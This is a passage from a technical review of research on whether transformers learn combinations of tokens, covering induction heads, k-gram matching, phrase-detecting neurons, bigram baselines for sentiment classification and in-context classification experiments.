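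One of these mixtures can have a larger dot product with a different mixture than with itself. Suppose the embeddings of *a* and *b* are perpendicular and have length 1. The history *a b* is $\tfrac23a+\tfrac13b$, and its dot product with itself is 5/9. Its dot product with the history *a a*, which is *a*, is 2/3. A head that used these dot products would therefore attend more to *a a* than to the matching history *a b*. Layer normalisation can fix this by giving every mixture the same length, so that the dot product is largest when two mixtures are identical.

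With this device, Rajaraman and colleagues needed only three layers with one head each, whatever the value of k. At each position, the first layer summarises the last k tokens, including the current one, and the second summarises the k tokens before the current one. The third layer matches the two kinds of summary. *What One Cannot, Two Can* saves a layer by using the feed-forward part after the first attention layer. The feed-forward part takes the summary of the preceding k tokens, removes the oldest token, adds the current one and rescales the result. This produces the summary that includes the current token without another attention head.

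| Layers | Heads in the first layer | Needs feed-forward parts and normalisation? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k | No | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Grows with log k | 1 | No | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |

The compact versions need more precise numbers. The oldest token's weight in the mixture is exponentially larger than the newest one's, so the number of bits per parameter must grow with k. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved a limit for attention-only models with one head per layer, in which every head before the last layer attends by position alone. Such a model cannot form a kth-order induction head with two layers if k is 4 or more, or with three layers if k is 6 or more.

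These results show what weights could do, but training can reach similar solutions. Edelman and colleagues had reported that models with one head did no better than counting what followed the last token. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers for longer. Two layers with one head each learned to use the last four tokens, and three layers learned to use the last eight, the largest number they tried. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports that in the first layer of a two-layer model trained with k = 3, attention rises steadily from the nearest of the three preceding positions to the farthest and is zero beyond them, as in the construction. The paper's proof that gradient descent finds such a solution covers only k = 1.

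A first-layer head that builds k-tuples this way spreads its attention over several tokens and gives the immediately preceding one the least. It would score poorly on the usual test for previous-token heads, so researchers who ran only that test on a classifier could miss it.

### Why training pauses at shorter combinations

The progression Edelman and colleagues reported, from single tokens to longer combinations, also appears as steps in the loss. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a transformer on sequences in which each token depended on the previous three. Its loss levelled off at the value for each shorter combination before falling to the best possible value.

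They explain these pauses using the gradient of the loss. If $\hat p(x)$ is the model's prediction for the sequence $x$, and $p(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the true probabilities, then

$$\nabla L=\mathbb E\,\bigl\langle \hat p(x)-p(\cdot\mid x),\ \nabla\log\hat p(x)\bigr\rangle$$

The first term in the brackets is the model's error, and the second is how its prediction changes when the weights change slightly. A model that uses only the last token makes large errors on individual sequences because it ignores the token before that. But if it has learned the right average probabilities for each last token, its errors after that token average to zero. Varre and colleagues proved that small changes to such a model's weights alter its prediction by an amount that also depends only on the last token. The errors therefore cancel, and the gradient is close to zero.

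Small changes don't help in this circuit because the model can use a token two places back only if a first-layer head copies it and the second layer compares it. Changing the comparison has no effect if the head copies nothing, and changing the head has no effect if the second layer ignores what the head copies.

In a smaller experiment, where each token depended on the previous two, the model had two first-layer heads. At first, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. Then both attended to the previous token, and the loss stayed level for a long time. Finally, one head shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the loss fell again.

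The theorem assumes very long sequences and very large attention scores, so in practice the gradient is small but not zero, and noise or the curvature of the loss eventually lets training progress. Varre and colleagues studied next-token prediction, but the gradient formula has the same form when the model predicts a label, so a classifier could plausibly stall at single words in the same way.

### Longer matches in trained language models

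Trained language models do more than match the last token. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models sequences that repeated a few blocks, each containing the same random tokens in a different order, such as *b c a* and *c b a*. Because *c* is followed by *a* in the first block and *b* in the second, a head that only looks up what followed *c* cannot determine which to predict.

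Some induction heads attended to all the tokens that had followed *c*. Others, in later layers, came to favour those from the right kind of block as the sequence went on. When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

They then looked for the source of the context in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In layer 13, one head always attended to the previous token. When they removed this head, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right block.

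Removing the layer-13 head should have damaged the basic lookup if the head had supplied only the identity of the previous token. Saanum and colleagues suggest that it also passes on information from earlier tokens through a chain of heads. In "not very good", for example, a previous-token head in one layer copies "not" to the position of "very". A similar head in a later layer then copies the information at "very", which now includes "not", to the position of "good". Each further head in the chain can add information from one token further back. The experiment fits this explanation but does not trace the chain, and another head may have supplied the identity of the previous token.

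The same model also handled ordinary language. One prompt mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returned to the Alamo and ended with "San". An induction head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in layer 2 attended to both about equally. The useful clue, the Alamo, was several words away from the final "San", so the later head used more than a match between neighbouring tokens.

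*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, November 2026) measured how attention grows with match length in novels, across all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B. It compared the attention on each possible induction target with the head's average attention at the same distance. Targets after a one-token match got 1.71 times the average, those after a two-token match 3.80 times, and those after a match of three or more tokens 4.6 times. Of the 107 heads with a strong preference for one-token matches, 101 had a clearly stronger preference for longer ones.

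Oskin compares this with the exponential rule of D'Angelo and colleagues, which fits only partly. Under that rule, with equal match weights, each extra matching token would multiply attention by the same factor. Here the second token multiplies it by 2.2 and the rest by only 1.2. This may be because a head's total attention is limited. In the head with the strongest preference, about half the attention already goes to matches, and the figure rises from 21 to 176 for two tokens and then falls to 147.

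The census also suggests that k-token matching plays a limited role in attention. Oskin excluded attention on tokens such as the start marker, which heads attend to when they have nothing to copy. Only 1.7% of the remaining attention went to tokens that had followed the last occurrence of the current token. Sixteen heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current token often chose an occurrence that a longest-match rule would not. In about four-fifths of the cases where these heads were right and the rule was wrong, the words before the chosen occurrence did not match those before the current token at all. After "said the", for example, the heads could attend to "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier. Oskin did not remove any heads, so these results describe where attention goes rather than what each head contributes.

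### Neurons that detect phrases

A model can also treat a phrase as a unit without finding an earlier copy of it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. A neuron here is one of the numbers a feed-forward layer computes between its two matrices. They tested 21 terms on Pythia 1B and found many neurons in early layers that responded to a term but not to either of its words when paired with a different word.

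A neuron can do this if attention has already brought "social" to the position of "security". Like the vote for "slow" and "beautiful", it can give each word one point and subtract 1.5, so only the two together produce a positive output. Gurnee and colleagues note that a simple model of phrase detection predicts such large negative constants, and they observed them in the early layers. Most of these neurons also respond to unrelated phrases, so the transformer has to combine several neurons to identify a phrase.

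Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the role of attention from that of the feed-forward layers. They split words that Llama 2-7B stores as one token into two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", and checked whether the vector at the second piece came to resemble the model's usual vector for the whole word. The vectors matched well for "poor" but badly for "error" split into "err" and "or".

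Both words end in the same piece, so any difference between them at that position must come from the earlier piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of the second layer from the run with "poor" into the run with "error". Across thousands of such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the vector for the word it was copied from. For words that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved it 1% of the way, while copying the feed-forward output moved it 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the current piece.

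Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve language models they tested. In longer words, the middle pieces passed information along, much as in the chain of previous-token heads. Two-piece words needed about three of Llama 2-7B's 32 layers, and six-piece words needed about seven.

The effect was much weaker for ordinary neighbouring words. In phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output moved the result only 6% of the way, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The experiment also doesn't cover phrases such as "not good", because the model has no single token to compare them with. The experiment shows that early layers can combine tokens into units, but not that they do so for every pair that matters to a sentiment label.

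Phrase detectors may sometimes occur beyond the early layers. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that components responding to particular word sequences are spread fairly evenly across GPT-2's layers, but are mostly in the early layers of small Mamba models, which carry a running state instead of using attention.

Some developers now give models a separate memory for phrases. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added Engram, a table of learned vectors that the model looks up using the last few tokens. They argue that ordinary transformers use several early layers to rebuild fixed phrases and names. Keeping total parameters and computation per token constant, they got the lowest loss when they moved about 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token into the table. *Let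 the Gate Decide* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model with such tables in blocks 2 and 15, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar design.

### Counts from a prompt and counts from training

An induction head counts what followed a combination of tokens in the current text, and those counts don't carry over to the next text. A phrase neuron's weights reflect what the model learned from its whole training set, so the neuron can respond to a phrase that occurs only once in a review.

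The conjecture needs the second kind. The text of a review does not show that "not dull" is usually a sign of a favourable review, however often the phrase occurs in it. The model has to learn this from the labels of other reviews and store it in its weights. The copying heads in the first layer could still supply the pairs, but the second-layer head only counts matches, and that count does not show whether a pair is usually a sign of a favourable review.

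Models can also learn fixed statistics first, as in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a simplified two-layer transformer on a target with two parts. One was a fixed rule that used the token two places before the last one, and the other required an ordinary induction head. The model partly learned the fixed rule first, and the induction head appeared abruptly after a long delay. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the gradient containing products of parameters that start small, much as Yao and colleagues did for combinations of tokens.

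Large language models also learn fixed sequences gradually. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that their predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, and so on up to sequences of at least five words. These frequencies come from large collections of text rather than from the prompt, so they are closer to those in the conjecture, but they concern the next word rather than a label.

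### More pairs than the reviews can cover

A labelled dataset may be too small to show how most combinations relate to the label. The 50,000 IMDB reviews average 239 words each, which gives about 12 million tokens in total. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word occurs about 1,200 times on average. But there are 100 million possible ordered pairs of words, so at least 88% of them never appear side by side in the data, even if no pair repeats. There are a trillion possible triples.

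Some words are much more common than others, so pair counts vary widely around the average. If two words each make up one in a thousand tokens and occur independently, we would expect to see them side by side in a given order about 12 times. If each makes up one in ten thousand, the expected number is 0.12. Even 12 occurrences are weak evidence, because a pair with no connection to the label would still split 9 to 3 or more unevenly about 15% of the time.

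The number of combinations grows so quickly with k that more text helps less than we might hope. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the practical limit for models that count word sequences at four or five words. Cheng and colleagues say that keeping a separate entry for every possible sequence is intractable. In Engram, several sequences can share an entry, and the model reduces an entry's influence when that entry does not fit the context. This works partly because a small number of common sequences account for most lookups.

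A classifier could in principle keep statistics for common pairs such as "not good" and use single-word statistics for the rest, much as a smoothed n-gram model does. It could also start from a language model that has learned from far more text how to represent phrases, and use the reviews only to learn which phrases are favourable.

The model may instead learn a rule about kinds of words. Words such as "good", "great" and "enjoyable" may have similar embeddings, so a model could learn from common pairs that "not" reverses praise, and apply this to "not enjoyable" without having seen that pair. It would then be using combinations of tokens without depending on how often each combination occurred in training. Researchers could test for this with pairs that never occurred in training but whose separate words were common. A model that relies on pair statistics would have to fall back on the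 single words, and would tend to classify "not enjoyable" as praise.

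## When a transformer is trained to label whole texts, does it use combinations of tokens?

Sentiment classification is the task behind the conjecture, but it has the least direct evidence. A direct test would remove the induction heads from a trained sentiment classifier and check whether it starts misclassifying phrases such as "not dull" while still scoring single words correctly. Wu and colleagues left this test for future work. The closest studies measure how much word pairs help, prove what very small classifiers learn, or track what changes from layer to layer in larger ones, but none removes induction heads from a sentiment classifier.

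### What word pairs add

Training does little to make a network learn combinations of tokens that barely improve its predictions. *Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) measured the improvement in much simpler classifiers. Some were given only which words a text contained, and others were also given which pairs of neighbouring words it contained.

Their simplest method, naive Bayes, does almost exactly what the conjecture attributes to the later layers. Let $p_s$ be the number of favourable texts that contain the word or pair $s$, plus 1, and let $q_s$ be the same for unfavourable texts. The weight of $s$ is

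$$r_s=\log\frac{p_s/\sum_{s'}p_{s'}}{q_s/\sum_{s'}q_{s'}}$$

Like signed frequency, this weight is positive for anything more typical of favourable texts and negative for anything more typical of unfavourable ones. The classifier adds up the weights of everything in the text, plus a constant if one label is more common than the other.

Suppose the two totals are equal and "good" appears in 600 favourable and 400 unfavourable reviews, "not" in 450 and 550, and "not good" in 10 and 40. The weights are then 0.40, −0.20 and −1.32. Adding the weights of the two words gives "not good" a score of 0.20, which is favourable. Including the pair's weight lowers the score to −1.11, which is unfavourable.

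Pairs improved the accuracy of all three of Wang and Manning's main methods on the IMDB film reviews:

| Method | Words only | Words and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 83.55% | 86.59% |
| Support vector machine, a linear classifier that learns its weights | 86.95% | 89.16% |
| Combination of the two | 88.29% | 91.22% |

Pairs removed a quarter of the combined method's errors. The gains were smaller for one-sentence film reviews, between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points. In three tasks that required distinguishing newsgroup topics, pairs made the combined method slightly worse. Wang and Manning suggest that pairs help more with sentiment because it depends more on modified words, whereas a keyword is often enough to identify a topic.

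Longer combinations made little difference. Wang and Manning found that adding triples reduced accuracy slightly. A later reimplementation, *nbsvm* by GitHub user mesnilgr, reached 91.55% with pairs and 91.82% with triples. Most triples are rare even in 50,000 reviews, so counting them exactly adds little, even if longer phrases matter to readers.

The results come from linear classifiers, so they are better evidence about the reviews than about transformers. Word pairs carry information about sentiment that single words lack, but a classifier using only single words already labels 88% of the reviews correctly. Wang and Manning also kept very common words such as "not", which Wu and colleagues may have removed.

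### What survives when the words are shuffled

Another way to measure the importance of combinations is to break them up. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on several language tasks, including SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They selected sentences that each model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class, and changed the word order.

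| Change to the sentence | Predictions still correct |
|---|---|
| Swap two nouns | 97.78% |
| Shuffle blocks of three words | 90.56% |
| Shuffle blocks of two words | 88.35% |
| Shuffle single words | 84.04% |

These figures understate how much word order matters, because a model that guessed would still be right half the time. If shuffling turned some predictions into random guesses and left the rest unchanged, it would have to affect about 32% of the sentences to lower accuracy to 84%. For a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the same calculation gives 99% of the sentences.

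Keeping blocks of two words together prevented about 27% of the loss in accuracy. This probably understates the value of pairs, since cutting a sentence into two-word blocks preserves only about half of its neighbouring pairs. If a cut falls between "not" and "good", the two words will usually end up apart.

In many sentences, one word was enough to predict the label. A RoBERTa classifier labelled "the film's performances are thrilling" as positive with a confidence of 1.00, and shuffling the words changed neither the label nor the confidence. Across the SST-2 dataset, the sentiment of a single prominent word predicted the sentence's label at least 60% of the time. Pham and colleagues also estimated each word's contribution to a prediction by hiding words and measuring the change in confidence. Shuffling barely changed these contributions.

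Shuffling changes the order of the words in a sentence but keeps the same words. A model that detected "not" and "good" anywhere in the same sentence would therefore give the same answer after shuffling, even though it had used a combination of words. The experiment puts an upper limit on how much these classifiers could have depended on ordered phrases, but not on how much they depended on unordered groups of words.

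*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) trained models to fill in missing words in sentences whose words had been shuffled, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. The paper concludes that pretraining on missing words succeeds mostly because models learn "higher-order distributional statistics", such as which words tend to occur together, and probably not because they learn grammar.

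This supports the idea that text models rely on combinations of tokens, but gives little support to the proposed mechanism. In a fully shuffled sentence, the preceding token is a random other word from the sentence, so a previous-token head would provide no information about phrases. If such models still learn useful combinations, they must be able to learn them by other means.

### Learning that two words occur together

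The proof by Yang and colleagues shows how a small transformer learns a label that depends on two words. Half of the training texts contain both words and are labelled positive. The rest contain one or neither and are labelled negative. Every text also contains one common word, comparable to "the". The model has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward part without the usual non-linear step.

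Training has two phases. In the first, the attention weights hardly change, and each word adds its own score to the total. The two target words get positive scores, and the common word gets a negative one. If the scores are 1, 1 and −1.5, a text with both target words scores 0.5, a text with one scores −0.5, and a text with neither scores −1.5. The model now classifies every training text correctly by adding up scores for single words.

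In the second phase, each target word attends more to the other target word and less to the common one. This makes the model more confident in its correct answers, and the loss falls close to zero. So an attention layer can learn which words belong together from the labels alone, but only after the model has learned to classify the texts without using the pairing.

The simple vote works partly because each target word appears at most once. Suppose words can repeat and the classifier has only one attention head, whose output is a weighted average. A text containing only "slow" or only "beautiful" gets that word's score, which must be negative because the other word is missing. The score for "slow beautiful" lies between those two scores, so it is also negative, and the model labels that text incorrectly.

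Two heads avoid the problem if one detects "slow" and the other detects "beautiful". Each can contribute 1 if it finds its word, and the model can require a total above 1.5. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained a four-head model on a task of this kind, using 50 symbols and texts of varying length. It reached 99% accuracy on new texts when they trained all its weights together, 94% when they trained only the attention weights, and 75% with only the output weights. Training the attention weights clearly helps, but the model could still be using one head per word without representing the pair anywhere.

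Both tasks are easier than the four reviews, which cannot be labeled correctly by adding up single-word scores. The first phase described by Yang and colleagues would fail on those reviews, and their theorem does not cover that case.

### Why the output layer learns first

Han and Ghoshdastidar also explain why attention tends to improve late. In their main task, the model must decide whether a text contains one particular symbol. The model is nearly the same as the one-layer classifier of Wu and colleagues, and its score is

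$$f=\sum_i \gamma_i\,\beta_i-1$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight. If $\alpha_i$ is the attention score for symbol $i$, a small increase in it changes the output at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i}=\gamma_i\Bigl(\beta_i-\sum_j\gamma_j\beta_j\Bigr)$$

If all the output weights are equal, moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the score. Once the target symbol's output weight rises above the others, moving attention to that symbol raises the score, so training can improve the attention weights.

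Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that the model can learn the task if it takes one training step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, and then trains the output weights further. If it starts with attention spread evenly and takes the attention step first, it always fails to learn some target symbol properly, however well it trains the output weights afterwards. In experiments, the model reached 100% accuracy with the output step first and 76% with the attention step first. When they trained all the weights together, the output weights also separated before the attention weights did.

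The theorem covers a single attention layer, but Bietti and colleagues also saw the output weights improve first in their two-layer models.

A similar order appears in a theory of deeper models trained on ordinary text. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest terms in the first training updates of an attention-only transformer that predicts the next token. If the weights start very small, after $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ the output weights have grown roughly in proportion to $s\eta$, the value matrices to $(s\eta)^2$, and the attention scores to $(s\eta)^4$. When $s\eta$ is 0.02, these powers are 0.02, 0.0004 and 0.00000016.

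The output weights first learn which token tends to follow which. For tokens $i$ and $j$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the relevant statistic is

$$B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{V}$$

The pair statistic for tokens $i$ and $j$ is how often $j$ follows $i$, minus how often it would if every token were equally likely to follow. The value matrices combine these pair statistics with information about which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text. The attention scores combine both in a more complicated way.

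Another statistic in the theory measures whether two tokens tend to follow the same words, as "car" and "truck" do. This is one way a language model could learn to represent "good" and "enjoyable" similarly, and a classifier built from that model could then treat "not enjoyable" like "not good".

At this early stage, the formulas are the same for every layer, so Im and colleagues predict that the layers don't initially split into early ones that find dependencies and later ones that use them. The layers may specialise later, but the theory doesn't explain how. The theory is also about predicting the next token, so the pairs it describes may not be the ones that matter for a label.

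### Building larger combinations step by step

The strongest case for the conjecture's general picture comes from artificial data in which labels depend on combinations of combinations. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model to generate such data. The model replaces a label with a short group of symbols, then replaces each symbol with a group of lower-level symbols, and repeats this until it reaches the input tokens.

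Each symbol can become any of $m$ different groups, chosen at random, and no group stands for two different symbols. Groups that stand for the same symbol are interchangeable and called synonyms. The four reviews are an example with one level, since "very good" and "not bad" are two ways of writing "favourable".

Now suppose each review has two parts, such as "very bad, not good". Each part can be any of the four pairs, so there are 16 such reviews. If an early layer represents "very good" and "not bad" as praise and the other two pairs as criticism, the next layer has only four cases to learn: praise then praise, praise then criticism, and so on.

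The network can learn from the labels on whole texts to treat synonymous pairs alike, without labels for the individual pairs. If reviews are favourable when they end with praise, then "very good" and "not bad" occur in the second part of favourable reviews only. They have the same signed frequency, so training changes the network's response to them in similar ways.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of training examples a deep network needs for $L$ levels and $n_c$ labels grows roughly as

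$$n_c\,m^L$$

At about this number, the correlations between low-level groups and labels become large enough to distinguish from chance. The network's internal representations also stop changing much when one synonym replaces another. With two labels, three levels, groups of two symbols and $m=4$, the formula gives 128, up to a constant factor. These settings allow 32,768 different eight-token texts, so a network that learns the hierarchy needs to see only a small fraction of them.

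This method depends on correlations between the groups and the label. If a two-part review were favourable whenever its parts agreed, whether both were praise or both criticism, each pair would occur equally often under both labels and have a signed frequency of zero. The method could then no longer identify synonyms from the labels, just as single words give no information about the label in the original four reviews. The randomly chosen rules in the hierarchy usually leave some correlation at each level, but natural language may not.

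The networks in that study were mainly convolutional, so they combined neighbouring inputs by design, whereas a transformer has to learn which positions to combine. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers without a causal mask on sequences generated from a tree. One task was to identify the symbol at the root, which acts as the label for the whole sequence.

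The trained transformers' predictions were close to the best possible. During training, the models learned relations between nearby tokens before relations between more distant ones. Their attention patterns also followed the tree, with early layers combining tokens within small branches and later layers combining information from larger ones. This matches the conjecture that a classifier builds combinations in its early layers and uses them in later ones.

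But the result doesn't involve induction heads. The tree has the same shape in every sequence, so heads can attend to fixed positions without looking anything up, whereas reviews have no fixed layout.

### Sentiment models layer by layer

Evidence from trained text classifiers is less clear. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) examined a six-layer DistilBERT model that labels tweets as expressing anger, joy, optimism or sadness. In each layer, the study found the neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others and turned them into rules such as "if these two neurons are active and this one is not, the tweet is sad".

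The rules became much more accurate in later layers:

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% |
| 2 | 43.7% |
| 3 | 62.8% |
| 4 | 66.9% |
| 5 | 78.9% |
| 6 | 80.6% |

The whole model was also 80.6% accurate, so a small set of rules in the last layer was about as accurate as the model itself. This fits the third claim, that later layers decide the label. But the early layers could still have the necessary information, spread over many neurons in a form these rules can't capture.

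To find out what the neurons responded to, Geng and colleagues masked words and checked which rules stopped applying. In the first two layers, the main rule for sadness depended largely on common words such as "the", "I" and "of" in particular positions. Words such as "sad" and "depression" became more important in the middle layers. In the last two layers, the rule depended mostly on these and similar words, including "lost" and "nightmare". The same word often counted in several positions, which suggests that its presence mattered more than its position.

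This is evidence against the fourth claim, at least for this model and task. If the later layers classified tweets using the statistics of word pairs, we would expect the neurons to respond to pairs as well as to single words. But Geng and colleagues looked only for a keyword combined with a simple pattern, such as coming after a verb or at the end of the tweet. They did not test particular pairs such as "not happy", so they could have missed neurons that respond to them.

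Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, intervened on a 12-layer BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2. They call a token's vector a magnet if its direction helps predict the lengths of the other tokens' vectors. Vectors that point the same way as the magnet tend to be longer if the magnet is attracting and shorter if it is repelling.

In early layers, the repelling magnets are mostly grammatical words such as "the". In late layers of the sentiment model, strong attracting magnets include "stunning" and "compelling". Liu and colleagues set the strongest magnets to zero in one layer at a time, and compared the effect with that of setting the same number of randomly chosen vectors to zero.

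| Layer | Kind of magnet removed | Accuracy without the magnets | Accuracy without random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repelling | 61.1% | 77.9% |
| 2 | Repelling | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| 3 | Repelling | 81.8% | 89.6% |
| 10 | Attracting | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| 11 | Attracting | 76.3% | 91.0% |
| 12 | Attracting | 69.6% | 90.4% |

Liu and colleagues report that the intact model was 94.9% accurate on sentiment and 91.5% accurate on a separate task, identifying parts of speech. These figures may be swapped, because the part-of-speech model still scored 94.9% after they removed vectors from layer 10 or 11. The comparison with random vectors doesn't depend on either figure.

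The damage from interventions in the late layers suggests that the model had not yet computed its answer. If the cls token had already contained all the information needed for the prediction, removing the vectors of words such as "stunning" in layer 11 should have made little difference. But special tokens can also be magnets, so some of the interventions may have erased the cls vector itself. That would damage the prediction even if the vector already contained the answer.

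The first-layer result is also hard to interpret. A vector there has had little chance to collect information from other positions, so erasing it is much like deleting the word. The model might perform worse because it has lost the word, because it can no longer combine that word with others, or because an all-zero vector is unlike anything it saw in training.

Neither study isolates the effect of a phrase. A more informative experiment would copy the vector at "good" in "not good" into the same position in "very good" at different layers. If this reversed the label from a certain layer onwards, that vector would contain information about the negation as well as the word. Removing particular heads could then show how the information got there.

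### Induction heads without a causal mask

A sentiment classifier that combines tokens might not use induction heads to do so. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied whether these heads form in models that, like BERT-style classifiers, have no causal mask.

Catruna and Radoi trained small masked diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in missing tokens, and next-token models with the same architecture for comparison. All the models had one, two or three attention layers and no feed-forward layers. To test for induction, they used a sequence of 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and hid some tokens in one copy.

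The one-layer models learned almost no induction, while in models with two or three layers it appeared abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps. In the two-layer diffusion models, repetition made the correct token about 60 times as probable on average, whether the complete copy came before or after the missing token.

In the circuit's first layer, some heads copy information from the token on the left and others from the token on the right. Induction heads in the second layer use this information to find the matching place in the other copy and retrieve the missing token. In a three-layer model, the main induction heads were still in the second layer, although the last layer contained a weaker group.

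This differs from the usual circuit because the current token is hidden. The same mask replaces every missing token, so the query has to come from the neighbouring tokens. The first-layer heads therefore help form both the query at the missing token and the key at the matching position.

Removing these heads weakened induction, which Catruna and Radoi measured by the increase in the correct token's log probability. In one two-layer model, this increase was 3.59 with all heads intact. Removing the main left-neighbour head lowered it by 2.10, and removing the main right-neighbour head lowered it by 2.11.

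The models also matched more than one token on each side. The score rose from 2.28 when only the immediate neighbours matched to 4.29 when two tokens on each side matched, and longer matches added almost nothing. The circuit can therefore use a combination of four surrounding tokens to find the missing one.

The model may still treat the two sides largely as separate pieces of evidence. The score was 2.23 with only the left neighbours visible and 4.39 with both sides visible, which is close to the sum of the scores for each side alone. In another test, one possible answer matched only the left neighbour and another matched only the right. The model gave them nearly equal probabilities, and removing the left-neighbour head shifted the prediction towards the answer that matched on the right.

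These results show that induction heads do not require a causal mask, and that early heads can distinguish left neighbours from right ones when both help with the task. BERT also learns to fill in missing words before it is fine-tuned for classification, so a BERT-based sentiment classifier could start with similar heads, although the study did not examine BERT.

A classifier that starts with these heads may not use them to choose the label. The heads help fill in a missing word by finding the same surroundings elsewhere in the text, but a sentiment classifier normally receives a complete review with no missing word. Only the neighbour heads in the first layer would have an obvious use.

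## When small transformers learn to classify from examples in the prompt, where does the induction head form?

A review doesn't contain its own label, so an induction head in a sentiment classifier has no answer to copy. In-context classification puts labeled examples in the prompt, so the head can find one like the query and copy its label. When researchers trained two-layer transformers on this task, an induction head formed in the second layer and picked the label. It could only have formed there, so the experiments are less informative about where the head forms than about what each layer contributes and what changes when the labels stay fixed or the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

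### From item to label in two layers

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, gave a network eight items, each followed by its label, and then a ninth item to classify. The items were noisy vectors from hundreds of classes, which shared 32 labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer feed-forward classifier that took the vector at the last position as input.

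The network learned the usual induction circuit, with a label in place of the next word. In the prompt "A foo B bar A", the first layer stores A at the position of "foo". The second-layer head matches the final A to the stored A and copies "foo" to the last position, where the classifier uses it to produce the answer.

Neither layer is much use without the other. In a simplified version of the network, Reddy described the first layer by a number $\beta$, its preference for the preceding token, and the second by a number $\alpha$, the strength of its matching. With $N$ examples in the prompt, the attention on the correct label is

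$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}$$

The table shows the result for eight examples and some invented values.

| First layer | Second layer | Attention on the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Attends evenly ($\beta=0$) | No matching ($\alpha=0$) | 6% |
| Attends to the preceding item ($\beta=5$) | No matching ($\alpha=0$) | 6% |
| Attends evenly ($\beta=0$) | Strong matching ($\alpha=6$) | 11% |
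| Attends to the preceding item ($\beta=5$) | Strong matching ($\alpha=6$) | 95% |

This helps explain why the real network learned the task abruptly. For a long time its attention showed no clear pattern, and its accuracy rose slowly, only because it learned to guess one of the labels in the prompt. With 32 possible labels and eight in the prompt, this raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. Then both attention patterns appeared together and accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

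The slow phase seems to prepare the jump. Reddy added a third number, $\xi$, for how strongly the classifier turns a copied label into the matching answer. If all three numbers start at zero, changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$ has no effect on the loss, but raising $\xi$ lowers it at the rate

$$\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}$$

where $L$ is the number of possible labels. For 32 labels and eight examples this is about 0.04. If every prompt contains every label, it is zero, because the presence of a label is no longer a clue. Reddy tested this case in the simplified network, with eight labels and eight examples. Only two of six runs learned the circuit, and the other four settled on a worse solution.

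Each class kept the same label, so the network could memorize the labels instead of using the examples in the prompt. Which it did depended partly on the training data. More classes and more variation within each class made memorizing harder and favoured the induction circuit, as did prompts with several items from the query's class. When a few classes were very common and many were rare, roughly as words are in a language, the network memorized the common ones and used the examples for the others. But if some training prompts weren't guaranteed to contain an example of the query's class, the network always ended up relying on memory, unless Reddy mixed in prompts with new classes.

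### Many heads for the same job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used shorter prompts and a model with more heads. Each prompt had two labeled images of handwritten characters, then one of the two characters again. There were 50 characters and five labels, and each character's label changed from prompt to prompt, so memorizing the labels didn't help. The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Its accuracy stayed near 50% while it guessed between the two labels in the prompt, then jumped to 99.99%.

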